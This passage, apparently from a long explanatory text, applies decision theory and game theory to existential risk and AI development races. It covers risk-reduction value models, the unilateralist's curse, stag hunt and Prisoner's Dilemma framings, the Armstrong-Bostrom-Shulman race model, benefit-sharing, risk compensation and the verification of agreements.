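*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If we survive it, we get *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all the later ones, for a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

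Halving this century's risk adds 0.5*v* to the value of the future, however large the risk is. If the risk is 20% per century, the value rises from 4*v* to 4.5*v*. If the risk is 2% per century, it rises from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. When the risk is high, halving it raises the chance of surviving this century by more, but the future it saves is likely to end soon anyway.

Thorstad argues that high existential risk makes a long future less likely, which weakens the common argument that existential risk is the most important problem because the risk is so high and the future could be so long. In this model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth only *v*, the value of one century. That is still a great deal, since it includes the lives of everyone now alive, but it isn't astronomical, and work on poverty or disease might be comparably valuable.

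This result depends on every century having the same value. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the gain is *fv*/*r*, which is five times as large as before when the risk is 20%. But the gain now falls as the risk rises, so a pessimist has less reason to do the work than an optimist.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. On this view, humanity is in a time of perils because it acquired dangerous technology before learning to control it, and the risk will fall sharply once it learns to. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, which is close to the upper bound on the risk of natural extinction. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so it is worth 20*v*, compared with 0.1*v* if the risk stayed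 constant.

This reply requires the danger to end soon. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before it falls, the same effort is worth only about 2.8*v*, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. If it lasts for fifty centuries, the gain is back to about 0.1*v*. The drop also has to be very large, and Thorstad doubts that there are good enough reasons to expect one. For example, settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but much less from a hostile AI that could follow people there. Those who expect a steep drop often expect AI to cause it, by helping people to prevent war and stop anyone from building dangerous weapons. The AI would have to be safe and extremely capable, and it would have to arrive before another catastrophe happened.

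The time of perils matters even to someone who thinks it unlikely. Someone who gives the 20*v* model a probability of 1% and the constant model 99% should value the effort at about 0.3*v*, three times what the constant model alone implies. If the later risk were one in a million per century, even that 1% would make the effort worth about 200*v*. Thorstad's argument therefore shows that high risk isn't enough to make this work astronomically valuable, but the work could still be that valuable, depending on how the risk changes over time, which nobody knows.

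For someone who expects most centuries of human survival to contain more suffering than happiness, *v* is negative and the result changes sign. The calculation also can't be applied directly to s-risks, where the aim is usually to make the future less bad if humanity survives.

### Mistakes in comparing estimates

People often quote the probability of a catastrophe as if it were the probability of extinction. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, more than fifty times their 0.074% for extinction from nuclear war. A reader can catch this mistake by checking how many deaths the definition requires. If the definition also includes financial losses or a loss of human power, the figure is not just the probability of that many deaths.

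Other comparisons mix estimates that cover different periods or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three AI researchers' recent estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The average of 10%, 50% and 70% is 43%, but that isn't the probability of extinction over any particular period or under any particular conditions. If the risk is constant, 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, while 70% in three years is 33% a year. Irving's figure can't be converted to an annual risk without a period. Comparing Williams's with the others would require an estimate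 of how likely regulation or a coordinated slowdown is.

False precision is easy to miss when an estimate comes with a margin of error. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval around the Delphi panel's average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval measures how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how wrong the experts might be as a group. A larger panel would narrow the interval without making the experts better at predicting the future.

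The hardest cases combine a tiny probability with enormous stakes. Suppose that a charity claims to reduce the risk of losing 10^35 happy lives by 1 in 10^20. On paper, this saves 10^15 lives. But no evidence could distinguish a reduction of 1 in 10^20 from one of 1 in 10^40, which would save only a hundred-thousandth of a life. It would also be difficult to show that the charity does not increase the risk by the same amount. A useful test is to check whether the recommendation would change if the probability were a million times smaller, and then to ask what evidence favours the original number. Most of the estimates in the surveys above involve much larger probabilities. An estimate that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone could be badly wrong, but a 1% risk is large enough to act on, since people insure their houses against less likely events.

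## Working out which game the actors are in

Reassurance helps in a stag hunt, where a rival would like to hold back but is afraid of doing so alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it only shows the rival that it can cheat safely, and in Chicken, a state that promises never to race encourages the other to race. It is therefore worth finding out what the actors can do, want and know before choosing a plan.

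### What to ask about the actors

The first step is to identify who could cause the harm and who could prevent it. A treaty between two governments may be enough if only they can build a weapon. But if a thousand laboratories can build it, a treaty among the ten largest leaves out 990, and the least careful of those may determine whether the harm happens.

The next step is to find out what each actor wants most and fears most. If two actors can each restrain or race, which game they are in depends mainly on what each would do if it were sure the other would restrain, and what it would do if it were sure the other would race.

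| Best reply if the other restrains | Best reply if the other races | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | Prisoner's Dilemma, or Deadlock if both like racing together better than restraining together |
| Restrain | Race | Stag hunt |
| Race | Restrain | Chicken |
| Restrain | Restrain | Harmony |

Players in Harmony don't need an agreement. One way to tell Deadlock from a Prisoner's Dilemma is to ask whether both sides would accept a ban that neither could break. They would accept it in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both would gain, but refuse it in Deadlock, where neither side wants an agreement.

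What the actors can observe also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause their AI development at any time. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses at some point to let its rival or safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

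An actor can observe a rival without being able to check whether it is keeping its promises. For example, a satellite can photograph a data centre without showing whether the computers inside are training a forbidden system.

Finally, the game depends on whether the actors can count on meeting again, which makes cooperation easier. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The game ends when one of them succeeds, so cooperation is hardest when both think AGI is near. For example, suppose that accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives in a given round, while steady development brings 1 more than accelerating if it doesn't. If each country must choose one pace and keep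 to it, steady development by both is an equilibrium only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below one in eleven.

### How separate efforts combine into protection

An actor's reasons to help depend on how its effort combines with everyone else's. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) pointed out that the result can instead depend on the smallest or largest contribution. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applied similar distinctions to global public goods. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the effective total is 16 when contributions add up, 2 when the result depends on the smallest, and 9 when it depends on the largest.

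| What counts | Example | Protection | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | 9 | The most capable country, with help from the others |
| The weakest link | Containing a pathogen | 2 | Rich countries, for the defences of the weakest |
| The sum of efforts | Cutting emissions | 16 | Everyone, in agreed shares |

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, in Resources, argues that a country facing extinction from an asteroid would have enough reason to deflect it alone. But if two countries can do it, each would prefer that the other pay. This resembles the game of Chicken, and both may wait too long. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, similarly argues that the world tends to get too little of such protection because leaders would rather leave the cost to other capable countries. The countries should agree early on who will act and how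 the others will share the cost.

When protection depends on the weakest link, the country that already contributes 9 gains nothing by raising its effort to 10. It gains one unit by helping the weakest country go from 2 to 3, so paying for another country's disease surveillance can be in its own interest. Each country has a reason to match the others' effort but not to exceed it, much as in a stag hunt. When protection depends on the sum of all efforts, each country is tempted to let the others do the work, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

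Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) that free riding would be lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-effort games. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this.

One hazard can involve more than one rule. Inventing a vaccine is a best-effort problem, while stopping the disease at every border is a weakest-link problem. Similarly, one laboratory could invent a technique that makes AI safer, but the protection might still depend on the developer least willing to use it.

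### When one mistaken actor is enough

A weakest-link game can end badly even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which every member wants what is best for all and any member can act alone. Such a group acts too often because its most optimistic member decides whether it acts.

Suppose ten laboratories consider a harmful experiment, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. With *N* actors and an error probability of *p*, the chance is

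1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With fifty laboratories it is 92%, although each is as careful as before.

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and they became the country's most hated pest. Reassurance from others would not have stopped him, because a lone actor of this kind isn't afraid of them and believes the act will do them good.

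Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not be possible if they don't know who the others are, or if the evidence is itself dangerous, such as the recipe for a virus. Each can still become more cautious alone by estimating the act's value on the assumption that everybody else has decided against it. They could also let the group decide. If a majority of the ten laboratories had to approve, the chance of a mistaken experiment would fall from 40% to about three in a million, provided their errors were independent. If they all relied on the same faulty study, a vote would help much less.

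When the lone actor is right, caution can prevent a beneficial act. In the paper's model, each actor's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If four actors each go ahead whenever their estimate is above 0, there is a 50% chance that at least one performs an act worth −1. Raising the threshold to 1, roughly the best level for four actors in the model, lowers that chance to 9% but raises the chance that nobody performs an act worth 0.5 from 1% to 23%.

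Vetoes create the opposite problem. If each of ten countries can block a good treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the treaty fails 40% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends lone actors and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history does not clearly support their principle of deferring to the group. A doctor who reveals an outbreak that officials want to hide is also acting alone. The case for deferring is strongest when an act is irreversible, since a group that wrongly waits can usually still act later.

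### One AI race as three games

A race between two states to build superintelligent AI can be any of the three basic games, depending on what each side believes about winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, illustrates this with a model. If neither state builds the AI, each gets 0. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 10 and the loser gets −10. If the winner loses control, both get −90. When both race, each is equally likely to win.

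The rows of the table differ only in how likely each side thinks the winner is to lose control. The post uses the same probability regardless of how many states race, but the last row extends the post's model by making a race between two states riskier than an effort by one state alone.

| Believed chance of losing control | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
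| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |
| 5% if one races, 30% if both do | 5 | 0 | −27 | −14 | Chicken |

At 5%, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is better than mutual restraint. Racing is also the better choice if the rival races. At 20%, a state no longer wants to race alone, but it will still race if it expects the other to. In the last row, a state would like to be the only one racing, but it would rather lose than face the danger of a race in which both sides cut corners.

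The risk of war, like the risk of a loss of control, could make the race a game of Chicken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. The game would be Chicken if both sides thought that racing each other made such a war likely enough.

### The dispute over the AI race

Those who consider the race a Prisoner's Dilemma stress how much a state could gain by cheating. The forum post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be very unstable because a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them for retaliation, but on the view Ash is answering, building a superintelligent AI amounts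 to using it, so a state that had held back could not retaliate in time.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to build superintelligent AI is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. They accept for the sake of argument that the first such AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected this might attack before the AI was finished. An AI able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would make it harder to control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would hold back if it expected the other to do so.

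The argument is persuasive about the danger, but a state could accept all of it and still think that racing alone is worth the risk. Abraham and colleagues state the condition precisely. Let *A* be the payoff to the country that gets AGI first, *B* the payoff to the other, *x* the chance that a country wins by going steadily while its rival accelerates, and *c* the shared cost of the added danger. The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if

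(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and in a stag hunt if *c* is larger. With *x* at 0.3 and *A* − *B* at 100, the dividing line is a cost of 20. Their model leaves out Chicken because it assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which they list as a limitation.

Ash thinks the risk of doom would have to be well above 50% before restraint made sense. By the forum post's dividing line, that holds only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough to make the race a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. One reader objected that someone who hopes to shape the whole future might value winning more than they fear doom, which would raise the required risk.

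Even in a stag hunt, states may not trust each other enough. In the stag hunt table at the start, restraint pays only if the other side will hold back with a probability of at least three quarters. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect, because a state needs less confidence the worse a race would be. In the forum post's model, if *q* is the chance of losing control, restraint pays only if the other side will hold back with a probability above

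10(1 − *q*) / 90*q*.

At a 20% risk, the required confidence is 44%, which supports their argument. At 11%, it is 90%, so states that fear the race only slightly more than they want to win it would need very good inspections.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the game depends on how much harm losing control would do. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low, two evenly matched states both race if the harm is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

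The dispute is therefore mostly about what governments believe, which a theorist can't settle by choosing plausible payoffs. Anyone who calls the race a Prisoner's Dilemma should be able to say how dangerous each government thinks the race is.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

A diagnosis based only on the subject is a warning sign. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma, brinkmanship with Chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. These are reasonable first guesses, but in the model above, the same capability race became all three games.

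Looking at a single round can also mislead, because the risk from unsafe development can accumulate over a race. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each per round if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. A single round is therefore Deadlock, and neither player seems to want an agreement. Over the whole race, though, players who are always safe expect 59 each, while players who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both would do better by being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

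The two sides may be playing different games. Suppose one state puts the risk of losing control at 5% and its rival puts it at 20%. The first will race whatever its rival does, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Reassurance can't help, because the second state is right to expect the first to race. Unequal strength can have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leader, confident of winning, pauses for safety, and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

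Actors' behaviour can also show that an analyst has misidentified the game. If a government keeps racing after inspectors convince it that its rival has stopped, it was not in a stag hunt, because in a stag hunt each side prefers to stop if the other does.

Perhaps the easiest mistake is to treat a state or a company as one player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party also has to win the next election, which can favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Katzke and Futerman treat the concentration of power as bad for the state, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit. A leader might also hope that superintelligent AI would cure ageing in time to save their own life. Working out the payoffs separately for every faction that can act alone avoids this mistake. If diplomats want restraint but an intelligence agency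 can run a secret AI project without them, the agency's payoffs determine whether the state keeps a promise to stop.

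## Slowing a race in which speed is bought with safety

Testing an AI system takes time and computing power that its developer could use to make it more capable. A developer that cuts its tests short is more likely to finish first, but also more likely to build a dangerous system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this trade-off that is simple enough to solve by hand. The model shows what makes rivals take fewer precautions, though it doesn't settle whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

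### The model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*, or how much it dislikes losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

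The number µ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping its precautions. This usually doesn't change who wins if µ is 10, but if µ is 0.1, the team that takes fewer precautions nearly always wins.

### The equilibrium with two teams

Suppose that neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, perhaps because nobody knows how hard it is to build the AI. Both choose the same *s*, so each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε wins an extra ε/µ of the time. Each extra win gives it *s* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, a gain of *es*. But in the half of races that it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/2. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

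*es*/µ = 1/2, so *s* = µ/(2*e*).

If the formula gives more than 1, both teams take full precautions. When µ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance falls to 37.5% when *e* is 0.8 and to zero when *e* is 0.5. For *n* teams, *n* replaces the 2 in the formula, because a team that would win only one race in *n* loses less by taking risks.

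The calculation changes if both teams know each other's capabilities. Let the leader be ahead by Δ. The other team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's, which would give it slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is therefore secure as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without inviting a challenge, so it sets its level of precaution at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.05 means a 95% chance.

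A team might also know its own capability but not its rival's. In a race between two teams, a team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The next table gives the average chance of disaster in each case, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams | µ | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
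|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Raising µ or lowering *e* never increases the danger. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about themselves or their rivals. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm. If teams already know about themselves, whether it is safer for them to learn about their rivals too depends on the other values in the model. With two teams, learning about each other increases the danger when µ is 2 and *e* is 1, but reduces it when µ is 1 and *e* is 0.5.

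Extra teams usually increase the risk. In the last two rows, however, the risk falls from 3% to 1% if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

### Sharing the gains

Rivals can reduce enmity by agreeing that the winner will share its gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to such a promise by companies. Suppose enmity is 0.8, so success is worth 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. If the winner gives the loser 0.2, the winner keeps 0.8 and the loser has 0.4. The loser then gets half as much as the winner, which is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with µ at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 59% to 42%.

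The effect is larger in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. One will win a commercial prize, and being faster improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. In the main scenario, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If speed has no effect on who gets the prize, they take 55 months and the risk is 12%. Splitting the prize equally would do the same in this model, because each laboratory would expect a third of it either way.

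These are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example. The result also depends on the starting risk. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap between the risk when the laboratories race and the risk at the pace that is best for all three together, but 69% of it when the starting risk is 25%.

Sharing could backfire by attracting competitors, an effect that models with a fixed number of teams leave out. If the sharing that lowered enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 also drew in three more teams, the 59% in the example above would rise to 67%. One remedy is to reward rivals for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only if the gap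 between leader and laggard falls within certain ranges. Any such arrangement also requires the loser to believe that the winner will share as promised.

### Making safety cheaper

If researchers find a way to get the same safety while giving up half as much speed, the effect in the original model is the same as doubling µ. With two teams that know only their own capabilities and an enmity of 1, this would cut the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%.

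*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how making safety easier to achieve can instead increase total risk. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Waiting can be worthwhile because a state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk.

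In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance, the states can settle on not deploying it until one of them has mastered the technology. If safety research reduces the 21% to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage, so each deployment carries a 16% risk instead of at most 5%. Once the most powerful version's risk is below about 17%, further safety improvements do reduce the total risk, because both states are already deploying that version.

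This is called risk compensation, and it is more likely between moderate rivals than bitter ones. Bitter rivals may already be using the dangerous version, so making it safer can only help. Reducing enmity never raises the lowest risk the two states can achieve, but it can cause safety research that would have helped to lead them to deploy the dangerous version instead.

In Gan's model, risk compensation cancels only part of the benefit. If all three laboratories have to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they also raise the share they use for capabilities from 50% to 75%, which they take from the share reserved for customers. The risk still falls from 75% to 54%. Making safety research more productive has a similar effect, and faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain.

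In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, faster safety progress favours restraint, because a firm that never develops AI beyond what is safe can then grow almost as fast as one that races. But a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can.

The models give different results because they assume different initial behaviour by the actors. Safety research is most likely to backfire when actors are holding back from a technology only because it is so dangerous, as some governments may be doing with fully autonomous weapons. If developers are already racing at nearly full speed, making safety easier to achieve will probably reduce the risk, though by less than engineers would calculate from the technology alone.

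### Requiring precautions by law

A government could instead require precautions. Han and colleagues have studied when this is needed, using evolutionary models in which strategies spread if they earn more than others. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers spend more and move more slowly than unsafe ones, but unsafe developers risk a disaster that harms only themselves.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment that used a game of this type. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe round in this game advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe round by 1, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Whether two companies would choose safe or unsafe rounds depends on the chance that a company that is always unsafe will lose everything.

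| Chance of losing everything | Equilibrium | Better for both companies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both unsafe | Both unsafe |
| 13% to 51.5% | Both unsafe | Both safe |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both safe or both unsafe | Both safe |
| Above 92.1% | Both safe | Both safe |

A safety rule helps the companies most between 13% and 51.5%, where both would like to be safe but neither will do it alone. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, assuring each company that the other will be safe may be enough. Above 92.1% a rule is unnecessary, and below 13% it leaves the companies worse off.

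The table counts only the companies' own gains and losses. If a disaster would also kill bystanders, a rule could be justified even if the risk were far below 13%. A rule that binds only one company is less useful, because the other company gains half a step on it in every round.

### Changing what rivals know

The finding that information is dangerous depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

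exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2, 73% if it is 10 and 99% if it is 50. The risk of disaster usually rises with *m*, since there is little point in cutting corners if luck decides the race.

When states are open about their capabilities, those that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close drop their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer than secrecy if *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The choice may not matter much, however. With the same enmity and range of capabilities but no luck, the formulas from 2013 give a risk of about 49% with openness or secrecy.

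The Cold War provides examples of both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States could not check this, feared that it was far behind and built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, so accurate information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, the United States hurried to launch its own and did so four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

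Openness can also help a laggard catch up. This is dangerous in the original model, where close races are the worst. Stafford and colleagues find the opposite if enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a fair chance of working. Such a laggard gambles on technology it barely understands, and becomes more careful once it has caught up. A laggard with no real chance of winning gives up, so helping it become a serious competitor makes the race more dangerous. The experiment with human players supports the claim that laggards gamble, since those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. But the players were not governments, and they risked only their winnings in a game.

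The best argument for openness is that real developers can change their precautions over time, so they can respond if they see a rival speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, how much this helps depends on the risk. If the risk is low enough, openness can't sustain restraint. At intermediate levels, firms can keep to a safe pace only if new systems become visible soon enough after a firm builds them. If the risk is high enough, restraint is possible however long that delay is.

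Sharing discoveries has a different effect from revealing how advanced one is. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead. The three laboratories in Gan's model would then slow to the pace that is best for all of them, taking 69 months with a 6% risk. This could fail if they published late or kept some research private. Foreign rivals could also use the published work, a possibility the model leaves out.

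### Reducing the number of competitors

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Gan's model shows why this might help. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the total danger. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what they all stand to gain. The first term contains *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the temptation to take the prize from the others. With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the threshold is 8.3%. If they chose one pace together, it would be 0.25%.

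With two laboratories, the threshold is 5.0% and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. The risk rises to 75% with three laboratories and 81% with four. These figures assume that a new laboratory adds danger only by making the others go faster. If each new laboratory also brings its own danger, the laboratories may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

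A merger can backfire by turning an even race into an unequal one. Suppose two of three equal rivals merge and pull ahead. By Stafford and colleagues' reasoning, the third may take more risks to catch up if it hates losing and its technology is good enough. It is more likely to give up if the new leader is very far ahead. Merging also leaves fewer people in control of the technology, which adds to the danger of a coup.

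### How well the models fit the race in 2026

The leaders of the race have said they would like to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to pace their development, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support. This suggests they consider a disaster worse than a rival's success, although such statements are easy to make. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

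The assumption of a single winner looks too strong for a market in which customers can switch to a better model. Gan's contest is milder: a laboratory that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. Nobody has measured how much a lead is worth, and Gan chose the value that makes racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capabilities. If a lead were worth half as much, the risk would be 49% instead of 75%. A race between states may be closer to winner-takes-all if the first superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

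The trade-off in the models is real, because speed and safety compete for the same chips and researchers. But the models leave out precautions that pay for themselves, such as making an AI follow its users' instructions reliably. Companies have a commercial reason to do that work even in a race, but less reason to look for rare failures that no customer would notice. Racing can also make safety harder to achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time to use AI systems at each level of capability for safety research, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race will make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on such research.

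Whether everyone shares the disaster depends on what goes wrong. An AI that escapes human control could kill people in every country, as the original model assumes, while a failed product mostly hurts the company that sold it. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold even if only the state that deploys the technology suffers. A larger problem is that the companies in the two economic models from 2026 care only about their own losses, so the pace that is best for all of them together could still be too fast for everyone else.

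In the original model, also, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, but a company that is behind can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that teams take fewer precautions the more the overall risk depends on the loser, because a team's precautions slow only that team but also protect its rival. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's, with µ at 1, an enmity of 0.8 and no luck, the chance of disaster is 37.5% if only the winner's precautions matter and 62.5% if the loser's matter equally.

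## Making an agreement that the parties will keep

Rivals who would all prefer a slower race can agree to slow down. Without a court to enforce the agreement, it will last only if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even when that party thinks nobody is watching.

### When honesty pays

Two players who repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely can each cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Let *T* be the payoff to a lone defector, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff from mutual defection. Payoffs in later rounds count for less, partly because the game may end before then. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now.

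Suppose it takes *k* rounds to discover cheating. A cheat gets *T* in each of those rounds and *P* in every round after that, while an honest player gets *R* throughout. Averaged over all rounds, with later ones discounted, honesty is at least as good if

*R* ≥ (1 − *d*^*k*)*T* + *d*^*k* *P*,

which rearranges to

*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 used at the start, the right-hand side is 0.5. If detecting cheating takes one round, *d* must be at least 0.5. If it takes three rounds, *d* must be at least about 0.79, and if it takes twelve, about 0.94.

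Verification matters because a government is more likely to keep an agreement if it expects cheating to be discovered quickly. If a round lasts a month, a government that values next month at 90% of this month will keep the agreement only if it expects cheating to be discovered within six months. One that values next month at 99% will keep it even if discovery takes more than five years. A leader facing an election may value the future more like the first government than the second.

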